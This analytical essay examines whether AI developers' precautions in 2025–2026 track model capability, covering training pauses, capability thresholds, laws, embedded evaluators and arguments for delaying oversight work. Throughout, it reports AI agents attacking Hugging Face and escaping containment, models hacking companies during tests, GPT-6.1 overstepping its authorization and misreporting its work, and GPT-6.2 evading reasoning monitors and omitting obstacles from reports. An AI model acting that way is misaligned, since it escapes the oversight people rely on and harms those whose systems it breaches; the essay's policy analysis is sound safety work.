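A company's sacrifices are better evidence of concern than its statements. A chief executive can express worry without spending any money, and a promise costs nothing until the company has to keep it, but delaying a model or moving engineers to other work costs money immediately.

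### Warnings before and after July

In January, well before the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that humanity was about to gain "almost unimaginable power" and might lack the maturity to use it. Critics had been complaining about such warnings for months. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, as saying in May 2025 that Anthropic turned legitimate concerns into sensational headlines.

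Amodei went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), which called for AI companies to slow down. He writes that he thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because models then couldn't act as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks an extra year or two would be very useful, because current models show what can go wrong.

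He gives two reasons for changing his mind. AI has begun to speed up the development of AI, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face showed how badly a large group of them can behave. He worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

OpenAI's leaders also connect safety concerns to capability. At the launch, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said, "At this level of capability, safety has to become our top priority" (Gulf News, *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*). On the same call, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said developers must be willing to slow down or withhold further scaling when they aren't confident enough in safety (The Straits Times, *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*). But they said this six weeks after OpenAI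 admitted its part in the attack, so the incident may have influenced them as much as the model did.

Many of their employees are worried too. More than 1,300 people across every American frontier AI company signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", according to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* The letter asks the government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development, which is a smaller request than an immediate slowdown. Fist and Khan think the letter implies that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that this would be dangerous, and that being able to slow down is a good way to deal with the danger. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the letter from their official accounts.

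### How capability thresholds work

Companies have also written some of their concern into policies that set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer has to add safeguards. If a company tests its models honestly and follows its policy, its precautions increase with capability even if nobody there feels more worried.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. In the April 2025 version, a model is "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before release. A model is "Critical" if it could open entirely new routes, and the safeguards must also cover development. For self-improvement, High means roughly that the model helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a good mid-career engineer as an assistant.

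Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" for similar dangers. The company runs tests meant to alert staff before a model reaches one of these levels, so that they have time to prepare.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with known weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. It treats its most capable models as having reached CB-1. In June 2026, its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 said that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but Anthropic judged that the model had not reached CB-2.

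These policies leave a lot to the company's judgement, especially when a test is inconclusive. OpenAI tightened its controls in August because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber, though it hadn't shown this. As models become harder to test, a company that assumes the worst in such cases will add safeguards earlier than one that waits for proof. The company that waits could look less concerned at a time when it knows less about its models.

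### What the laws count instead

Laws rarely measure capability directly. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

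New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has also passed one. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that a draft federal bill appears to draw on all three states' laws. The bill would apply to companies that have trained a frontier model and have at least $500 million in revenue.

Training compute is easy to count, but it becomes a less reliable measure of capability as methods improve. Suppose the compute needed to reach the same capability falls by two-thirds each year (an invented rate). If a model takes 10²⁵ operations to train today, an equally capable one would take about 1.1 × 10²⁴ in two years, well below the EU's threshold. Compute also doesn't reflect differences in how models are trained. For example, OpenAI had trained the model that led the attack on Hugging Face to be persistent.

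Revenue is an even weaker guide to danger, although it does spare small companies the cost of compliance. The FRONTIER Act, which six members of Congress introduced in July, might track capability more closely. Saxena (2026) writes in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that it would base duties on what a system can do. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the bill's audits and assessments would also depend on a company's revenue and resources, and that the commerce secretary could suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

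In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's law alongside its voluntary policy. He suspects that companies will write one document for the law and another that they actually follow.

### Seventeen months of precautions

The main precautions since July 2025 fall on both sides of the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026.

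| Date | Threshold or finding | What the developer did | Relation to incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High for biology and chemistry | Adds safeguards against dangerous requests | Before the 2026 incidents |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyber | Adds cyber safeguards | Before the attack |
| February to June | No formal threshold given for the delay | Anthropic holds Mythos back | Before the attack |
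| June | Anthropic finds Mythos 5 below CB-2 | Keeps its safeguards for CB-1 | Before the attack |
| August | OpenAI can't rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra | Pauses some training for two weeks and holds its largest run until 28 August | After the attack |
| 31 August | No new threshold | Anthropic reports pausing riskier training environments and halting outside cyber tests | After breaches in its own tests |
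| 1–3 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical for cyber | Begins a limited release and restricts full cyber abilities to a small group | After the attack |
| Late September | No new threshold | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models until 1 October | After another agent got out |
| 28 September | No new threshold | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | After the attack, but prompted by internal tests |
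| 17 November | OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement | Releases it with more monitoring and tighter containment | No specific incident |
| 30 November | No new threshold | Anthropic delays its next training run and pauses general releases | No specific incident, according to Anthropic |

The rows before July are the best evidence that capability alone can make a developer more careful. OpenAI adopted both High ratings as precautions, without waiting for a disaster or for proof that the models had reached that level. Anthropic had held Mythos back for about four months before anyone attacked Hugging Face.

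The steps after July are harder to interpret, because by then every developer knew about the attack. According to Constantin, OpenAI paused in August because of both the attack and strong results from internal tests of Astra on 7 August. Astra had taken no part in the attack. Outsiders can't tell whether either reason alone would have led OpenAI to pause.

OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's behaviour, not its capability. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. OpenAI apparently did sell the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol, judging by the prices in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Either OpenAI was stricter with the more capable model, or the smaller one behaved better.

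OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out seven weeks later, on 17 November, with the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, the first model OpenAI has deployed externally at the High level for self-improvement. Zvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the card as saying that the model behaves much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. In some tests, it is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It is also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work.

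That last weakness resembles one of OpenAI's reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. The card compares GPT-6.2 with GPT-6, not GPT-6.1, so GPT-6.2 may still report more honestly than GPT-6.1 did. But OpenAI released a model that was more capable than the one already on sale and in some respects harder to oversee. It added safeguards, as its policy requires, and accepted some remaining risk.

### What Anthropic gave up

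Anthropic's largest announced sacrifice was to put off the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company is moving more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, on top of dozens it had already moved. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the company may delay training further if it isn't satisfied by January.

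The company also paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei described the effect as "costly delays" (Scripps News, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

How much is six weeks worth? If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, or about 17.4 weeks, then the progress made in w weeks is

2^(w/17.4) − 1.

Six weeks corresponds to about 27%, and OpenAI's two-week pause to about 8%. Both figures are upper limits, because neither company stopped all its work. Amodei says leading American companies are often only a few months apart, so a six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead.

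Anthropic also won't use a newly trained frontier model to develop more capable models for the first 14 days, though it may use the model for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require a much longer minimum wait of 60 to 90 days. If a company trained a frontier model every four months, 14 days would cover about 12% of the time between models, and 60 to 90 days would cover between half and three-quarters.

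Outsiders can't confirm most of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date and nobody will see training start. Anthropic also decides for itself when its security is good enough. It kept releasing new products during the autumn, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November.

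The post also gives evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before its shares began trading, and listed its safety measures among the risks to investors. False statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties. The earlier decision to hold back Mythos may have set Anthropic back further. Amodei wrote in October that it had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

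Even so, Amodei rejects a full pause. He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, that the technology has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Zvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes AI can be made safe or how the company would notice if he were wrong. This seriously weakens the promise to stop, because the weaknesses in testing and monitoring that would make AI unsafe could also keep Anthropic from discovering the danger.

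### Letting evaluators in

Outsiders could check such claims more easily if they worked inside the companies. In his September essay, Amodei proposed embedding evaluators with about the same access as an employee. They would check whether a company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains its models and the finished products. Banks already work with government supervisors in a similar way.

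Amodei gave a frank reason for needing them. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", he wrote in a passage quoted in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026).

Anthropic committed to the idea without waiting for its rivals, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Altman nor Elon Musk endorsed the full plan, though Musk replied "Dario is right". By early December, Zvi described OpenAI as allowing "at least some form" of embedded evaluators. He doubts that either company has given evaluators full employee-like access, partly because both companies want to protect their trade secrets.

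Another difficulty is that evaluators can have business ties to the companies they assess. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first evaluator and will pay it directly. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will lead the work. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing trials with non-profits that would fund their own work, which would avoid part of this problem.

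An evaluator with a commercial interest could still find things that outside testers would miss. But the public can't rely much on a favourable report unless the evaluator is free to publish an unfavourable one. In both parts of his essay, Amodei calls for a law requiring embedded evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to end the arrangement after bad news. His other proposals for Congress are risk assessments before training or internal use, independent tests that could lead regulators to block a model, limits on AI-driven self-improvement, and safety conditions that companies must meet before they advance the frontier.

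### Similar models, different responses

The link between capability and concern looks weaker when you compare companies at the same moment. In August, OpenAI paused some of its training while Anthropic said it saw no need to slow down. On 31 August, Anthropic reported that it had paused some of its riskier training too. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on a capability index from Epoch AI, according to Zvi. Yet Anthropic paused general releases less than two weeks after OpenAI released its most capable model.

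The two companies repeatedly alternated as the more cautious one, although their models were broadly similar in capability. Each company's recent history and commercial position must therefore also affect how cautious it is.

Google has not announced a pause like those at OpenAI and Anthropic, although its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, agreed with Amodei's call for a slower pace. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost of other outlets' material, says the company rolled out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google initially restricted access to one of them, Gemini 4 Argon, which is harder to monitor.

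Google was also slower than Anthropic to disclose its incidents. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Gemini hacked three companies during tests in May and that Google disclosed this in September, after the Wall Street Journal asked about it. Anthropic found its own breaches by reviewing 141,000 test runs and announced them in July.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was less worried about the industry as a whole. ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. In the same remarks, he said Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. He may think each company can decide for itself when to wait, in which case the disagreement is more about coordination than danger.

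Independent ratings had found differences between developers before the incidents of 2026, so those incidents can't explain the differences. In its December 2025 AI Safety Index, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and xAI and Meta a D. Capability doesn't explain the grades well either, because Google and xAI both had models close to the frontier at the time. The grades depend partly on whether companies publish their policies, so they measure commitments better than what a company gives up for safety.

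The strongest evidence against a steady rise in concern is that Anthropic weakened a formal safety commitment while its models were improving quickly. In February 2026, it replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

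Anthropic also began to hold back Mythos in February, so it accepted a costly delay in the same month that it became less willing to promise a pause. A company can therefore sacrifice more even as it promises less. The new policy explains both decisions, because Anthropic believed it had a lead of several months that it could use for a delay.

Some apparent signs of falling concern have another cause. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported in September that AISI would not get to test Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol or GPT-6 Luna before release. Anthropic had already declined to give AISI Mythos 5.1. According to Politico's sources, the White House had asked both companies to let American authorities test the September models first. AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before release and later tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2. The refusals reduced outside oversight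 for a time, but they are weak evidence of how worried the developers were.

### Incidents, rivals, lawmakers and investors

Capability seems to determine which models developers are most careful with, and incidents help determine when they stop work. Before July, both companies added safeguards or delayed a model because of what it could do, but neither had announced a pause in training like the ones that followed. OpenAI halted training after the Hugging Face attack and again after the September escape. After the attack, it also introduced new monitoring, which adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers.

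Incidents can't fully explain developers' concern. Amodei says that no security or safety incident prompted Anthropic's November delay, though the attack on Hugging Face was one of his two reasons for wanting a slower pace. OpenAI based its ratings for GPT-6.2 on its tests of the model's capabilities. Developers also worry more about an incident if they expect the next model to be much more capable.

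Competition usually discourages developers from delaying a release, because a company that waits may lose customers to one that doesn't. Anthropic makes this point openly in its February policy. OpenAI claims on its launch page for GPT-6.2 Astra that the model scores higher than Claude Fable 5.2 on one test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. Under this pressure, a developer could become more worried and still release its next model on time.

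Amodei argues that competition can also spread good practice. When a safety practice draws recruits to Anthropic, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says other companies then take more interest in it. OpenAI's quick promise to match the commitment on evaluators fits this account. But no rival appears to have copied the six-week delay, which is harder to match than a commitment.

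Sacks and others attribute developers' concern to self-interest. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to obtain regulation that would protect it from smaller rivals. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, similarly argues that when rules suit companies with large legal teams, those companies get to write them and keep others out. Rich companies would indeed find it easier to comply with Amodei's proposals.

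The rules Amodei proposes would also bind Anthropic. In passages that Zvi quotes, he says that states should be free to pass stricter rules in most areas, and that following the rules should not protect a company from being sued. A company that only wanted protection would have asked for the opposite on both points. President Trump dismissed the September calls for regulation and called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax", so developers were not simply giving way to an administration that was about to regulate them. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's latest proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Some critics want stricter measures. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans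 to control.

Investors could encourage caution or discourage it. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, having warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures could reduce its revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors. It publicly announced the training delay on 30 November. Tech Trenches suspects that the company was presenting a known business risk as leadership on safety. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement, but index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons, so the rise doesn't show that investors liked the delay.

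## Do the limits of current models justify waiting?

Perhaps developers and governments should put off the most expensive oversight work until models are more dangerous. The worst harm it might prevent is uncertain and could be years off. Current models still fail at many ordinary tasks, and people did eventually stop the agents in the incidents of 2026.

### The case for waiting

To escape human control for good, a model would have to carry out a long plan reliably and have a goal that made the plan worthwhile. There's little sign that any current model meets both conditions. In a 2023 paper on frontier AI, the UK government reported that many experts thought an existential threat highly unlikely. To pose one, a system would have to outpace efforts to contain it, gain control over critical systems and keep people from switching it off.

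Existing safeguards have also improved along with the models. According to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, the time AISI's testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. Work on weak models also may not carry over to strong ones, so a safeguard that engineers design today could be useless by the time anyone needs it.

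Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, has come closest to making this whole argument. In 2024 he compared urgent work on controlling superhuman AI to trying to make jet airliners safe in 1925, before anyone had invented the turbojet. He doesn't think language models are a viable path to human-level intelligence, a view the French magazine Alliancy reported again in September 2026. One of his reasons is that small errors add up. If a model goes wrong with probability e at each step, its chance of getting through n steps without an error is

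(1 − e)ⁿ,

which shrinks towards zero as the task gets longer.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that language models break down in situations unlike their training data, and that making them bigger won't fix this. In September he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI with the full range of human abilities. But a system can do damage because it is unreliable, and Marcus doesn't treat these limits as a reason to wait. In 2023 he signed the open letter that called for a six-month pause in training, and told the US Senate that models should pass a safety review before wide release.

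Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have a different reason for calm, one that doesn't depend on models staying weak. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, they describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and argue that this requires neither drastic policy nor technical breakthroughs. They point to earlier technological revolutions, in which adoption was slow and uncertain. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they warned that readers who had adopted their view because GPT-5 disappointed them might not have understood it.

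Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, makes the most detailed argument about goals. He makes it in *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, an interview with Wiblin that came out in June 2026 but was recorded on 4 December 2025, before the 2026 incidents. Shah thinks catastrophic misalignment is plausible enough to justify a lot of work, and he usually plans for problems between three months and five years ahead. He would put off only some work, mainly preparation for when AI systems do safety research themselves.

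Most of these people, then, accept part of the argument but not its conclusion, which needs further premises. Waiting is safe if the limits of current models last. If they don't, waiting is still safe as long as somebody notices when they end and developers can build the safeguards before the danger arrives.

### Do short tasks produce short-range goals?

Shah grants that developers could easily, by accident, train a model to deceive people. But developers do reinforcement learning on tasks that last a week, or a month at most, so he expects the model to learn to get as much reward as it can within that time.

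Seizing power is a poor way to earn reward in a short task. Suppose a model would need three weeks to take over some servers and start benefiting from them. In a one-week task, it would gain nothing from the attempt and lose time it could have used to earn reward. Shah knows of no argument that rules out short-term deception generalising into longer-range ambitions, but he doesn't think we should expect it by default.

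This argument gets weaker as training tasks get longer. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic recalls three routes to misalignment that he set out in early 2024. He gave the highest probability of catastrophe, 20 to 25%, to reinforcement learning on tasks that involve influencing the world over long periods. If we assume that the longest training tasks double in length every four months, they would go from a week to a year in under two years.

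One practical obstacle is that a company can't repeat a year-long exercise thousands of times, but an agent may need only days for a project that would take a person a year. In July OpenAI described models whose actions could span weeks, though it didn't say how long their training tasks were.

Training can also have effects far outside the task. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), Owain Evans of the research group TruthfulAI explains that training a model on one bad behaviour can change its wider values and goals. He also suggests that good behaviour might spread in the same way. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes another way long-range goals could appear. If one copy of a reward-seeking model adopted an ambitious goal while working, it might pass the goal on to other copies.

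Shah's prediction could still be right. The bigger difficulty is that AI systems can do serious damage while pursuing only short-range goals. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to do well in a test. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt argues that present misbehaviour probably doesn't come from coherent misaligned goals or deliberate sabotage, but that it would eventually be catastrophic if nobody solved it.

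People could lose control without any hostile plan. According to the House of Lords Library, the 2025 International AI Safety Report called this passive loss of control, in which people stop overseeing AI properly because its decisions are too fast, complex or opaque, or because they trust it too much. Shah's argument is a good reason to worry less about a deliberate takeover by models trained on short tasks, but it doesn't justify a company's putting off monitoring them.

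### Have the limits lasted?

In July 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* cited some evidence that progress had recently slowed and argued that more urgent harms should come first. By February 2026, METR's estimate of the longest time horizon had roughly quadrupled, though the estimate is uncertain.

The reported behaviour of models in tests changed too. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* reported in December 2025 that none of the models AISI had tested showed harmful or spontaneous behaviour. By August 2026, Eastern Eye was reporting AISI tests in which models attempted cyberattacks, created fake identities and hid what they were doing, without being told to. The tests were different, so the two reports don't measure a trend. But a plan made in December that relied on the absence of such behaviour would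 have been out of date in about eight months.

LeCun's formula is correct for a fixed error rate, but the error rate has fallen. If each minute of human working time counts as one step, a four-minute horizon, which METR gives for GPT-4, corresponds to an error rate of about 16% per minute, and a twelve-hour horizon to about 0.1%. The formula is only a rough guide, since agents can notice and fix their mistakes. Still, halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of task a model can manage, so compounding errors don't set a permanent limit.

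Some limits have lasted. Models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and agents still can't reliably judge whether a scientific result is correct. Marcus and LeCun may be right that language models need new ideas to get past such weaknesses. But a lack of scientific judgement doesn't stop an agent from using a password that somebody left exposed.

The agents of 2026 came closest to meeting the first of the UK government's three conditions from 2023. They escaped environments meant to contain them, but they didn't gain control over critical national systems, and staff eventually shut them down. On this evidence, the worst case still looks some way off, though nearer than in 2023.

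The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect is plausible for the economy as a whole, but it offers less protection inside AI companies, whose own staff have taken up agents quickly. Shah himself thinks a misaligned model could do harm more easily there, because it has more permissions than a customer would give it. Kapoor and Narayanan evidently don't think that calling a technology normal settles how to control it. They responded to the year's events with more than 13,000 words in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), where they look for a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities.

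### Would anyone notice when they end?

Shah expects to see many problems in advance because progress is fairly smooth. Testing last month's model gives researchers a decent idea of what this month's can do. A company can also set its alert threshold well below the dangerous level, as Google DeepMind does.

The approach works best for capabilities. Shah says that a model's tendency to misbehave could change a lot from one model to the next, because small changes late in training can have large effects. Monitorability also changed sharply with GPT-6 Astra. In the interview, Shah had said he expected chain-of-thought monitoring to last about another four or five years, because a standard transformer can do only a few steps of reasoning in a row without writing something down. He also saw strong economic reasons for developers to keep it that way.

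Astra, which came out nine months after the recording, reportedly avoids this limit by reusing its layers. Shah's forecast may still come true, because monitors continue to catch more when they can read the reasoning. But one of the limits he relied on weakened much sooner than he seems to have expected.

OpenAI measured the drop in monitorability and published the result, which counts in favour of waiting. UK AISI had warned in May that text-based reasoning and models' limited ability to game tests might not last, and had identified more than twenty ways oversight could degrade. The experts it interviewed disagreed about whether models that reason without text would become dominant.

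AI developments are easier to miss when nobody measures or publishes them. Inc. Russia reports AISI's concern that companies use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some of them, so governments could learn about new abilities late. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect loss of control hasn't kept pace with the models. A model might also behave well until it was strong enough to succeed at misbehaving. Smooth progress on benchmarks would not reveal that strategy, and Shah accepts that safeguards have to hold up against it.

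### A safeguard that takes a year

Even prompt notice is useful only if it comes early enough. If a safeguard takes L months to build and horizons double every T months, then by the time the safeguard is ready, the horizon has grown by a factor of

2^(L/T).

If the length of the tasks AI models can handle doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year. Engineers who start a year-long safeguard project when the best model can handle two-hour tasks would finish when the best model can handle sixteen-hour tasks. To have the safeguard ready for 80-hour tasks, they would have to start when models can handle ten-hour tasks.

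| Time to build | Doubling every 8 months | Every 4 months | Every 2 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.8 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 1 year | 2.8 times | 8 times | 64 times |
| 2 years | 8 times | 64 times | 4,096 times |

The last column is hypothetical, but some researchers expect faster growth. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's AI institute, thinks much faster gains are likely in 2027 and 2028, according to 80,000 Hours.

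The doubling time has already surprised people who plan around it. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that AISI found the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every eight months, then in less than five months by February 2026, and that the strongest models have since improved even faster. Someone who started a year-long project using the first figure would have prepared for a 2.8-fold increase, whereas doubling every five months would produce a 5.3-fold increase.

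Some safeguards take months to develop, and others take years. OpenAI built much of its expanded monitoring in the three months after the Hugging Face attack became public, which corresponds to the horizon growing to 1.7 times its length. AISI spent five months on its hardest cyber range, which corresponds to growth to 2.4 times. Researchers have been working on debate since 2018 and still can't rely on it for open-ended work.

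International agreements are also slow. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants the G20 countries to sign a compact on AI at their summit in November 2027, a year after he announced the plan. He acknowledged that the world couldn't wait until then to act, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. In The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, says she loses sleep over how fast the technology moves compared with governments.

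The same formula gives the size of Shah's safety buffer. If the last test is a month old and the company needs three months to respond, horizons double in those four months, so the alarm must go off at half the dangerous level. If the response takes a year, it must go off at about a tenth of that level. A buffer that leaves more than enough time to build a new monitor may therefore be far too small if the response requires a new law.

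How much a longer horizon complicates oversight depends on the method, so an eightfold increase doesn't make a model eight times harder to oversee. A firewall that blocks all internet access works about as well during long tasks as short ones, provided the agent can't find a flaw in it, but a reviewer who has to follow the agent's plan will struggle more with long tasks. The example also assumes that engineers design for the model they have today. They could design for the model they expect in a year, but then they would be relying on a forecast, which waiting was supposed to avoid.

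### Can AI speed up the safety work?

Shah answers the lead-time problem by arguing that AI will accelerate safety research too. He expects most alignment work to look much like other machine learning research. If AI speeds up the work that makes models more capable, a company willing to devote the computing power to it should be able to speed up safety work in the same way. He thinks the differences between the two are large today but will be small by the time AI can do this research by itself.

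AI may already be having a large effect on capability research. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) cites METR's estimate that Anthropic's benchmark scores rose as much in one year as they would previously have risen in two, and that help from AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Without that help, progress would have been about 1.2 times its earlier rate. METR calls the estimate substantially uncertain. Salvaggio, who is sceptical of the larger claims about self-improving AI, points out that Anthropic commissioned METR's report, redacted the most useful evidence and was about to sell shares to the public.

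Redwood Research doubts that AI will help safety work as much as capability research. A model that optimizes mainly for its score does its best work where people can easily check the result. Capability research is often easy to check, because people can measure whether a new training method raises test scores. Careless AI work on safety could look convincing and still be wrong.

Suppose AI does the tasks it can handle four times as fast as people. If it can take on a share a of a research project, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

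1 / ((1 − a) + a/4).

If AI can speed up 90% of capability research and 50% of safety research (both figures are invented), capability work goes 3.1 times as fast and safety work 1.6 times. A safety project that used to take a year then takes seven and a half months, and in that time capability research makes as much progress as it used to make in almost two years. Shah would say the two shares will converge. If they do, the problem largely disappears, but the safeguards that developers need before then are still at risk.

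Shah's description of building Gemini suggests another delay, because AI may produce ideas for safeguards faster than Google can put them into a product. A model has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, and a change that makes it safer can unexpectedly break something else, so his team can make only a few safety changes at a time. Filters outside the model are quicker to update, but they can't fix every problem.

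He is more worried about governance, because he doubts governments will use AI to speed up their own work. Resources also differ greatly between countries. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the annual budget of the American counterpart to AISI at about $10 million, an eighth of the British institute's. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that if AI greatly accelerates progress, institutions won't have time for slow trial and error and will need to prepare beforehand.

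### What AISI knows and doesn't know

In May 2026, AISI judged that existing oversight techniques largely worked, which supports the case for waiting. But AISI added that newer methods weren't ready to replace them.

AISI's letter to Burnham on 30 November was much more urgent. Its leaders wrote that current safety techniques had significant limitations and that there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems". According to HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, a German summary, they added that no known method can fully ensure that models act as their developers intend.

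The letter said that capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them, though its writers remained "highly uncertain". According to Inc. Russia, they thought several things might slow progress, including shortages of computing power and new training data, and models' inability to interpret ambiguous results without help. Many of the letter's figures also came from the developers' own estimates. A UK AISI primer published the same day also said that progress could slow down as well as speed up.

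A lack of evidence that safeguards will work doesn't show that they will fail. Nobody could have proved in 1925 that jet airliners would be safe, and a sceptic can fairly ask AISI for evidence that safeguards will fail. By November there was some such evidence, because OpenAI had measured a loss of monitorability.

Shah agrees that we can learn little about future systems from today's success. He was originally worried about supervising models whose arguments people can't follow, and current models mostly aren't like that. Geoffrey Irving, the co-inventor of debate, told Reed (2026) that he expects a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. This makes it hard to use both halves of the case for waiting together, because if work on weak models doesn't carry over to strong ones, successful oversight of weak models is little reassurance about strong ones.

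Uncertainty about timing is also a poor reason to wait. Suppose a safeguard takes a year to put in place, and horizons are equally likely to double every four months or every eight. Over that year they would grow eightfold or 2.8-fold, an average of 5.4-fold. A plan that assumes doubling every six months would allow for only fourfold growth. The average is higher because the faster rate raises growth above fourfold by more than the slower rate lowers it.

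The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, took a position between AISI's two. Its experts concluded in February that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. They also described a dilemma for governments, which may lock in ineffective measures if they act too early or leave people exposed if they wait for conclusive evidence.

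### What it costs to start too early

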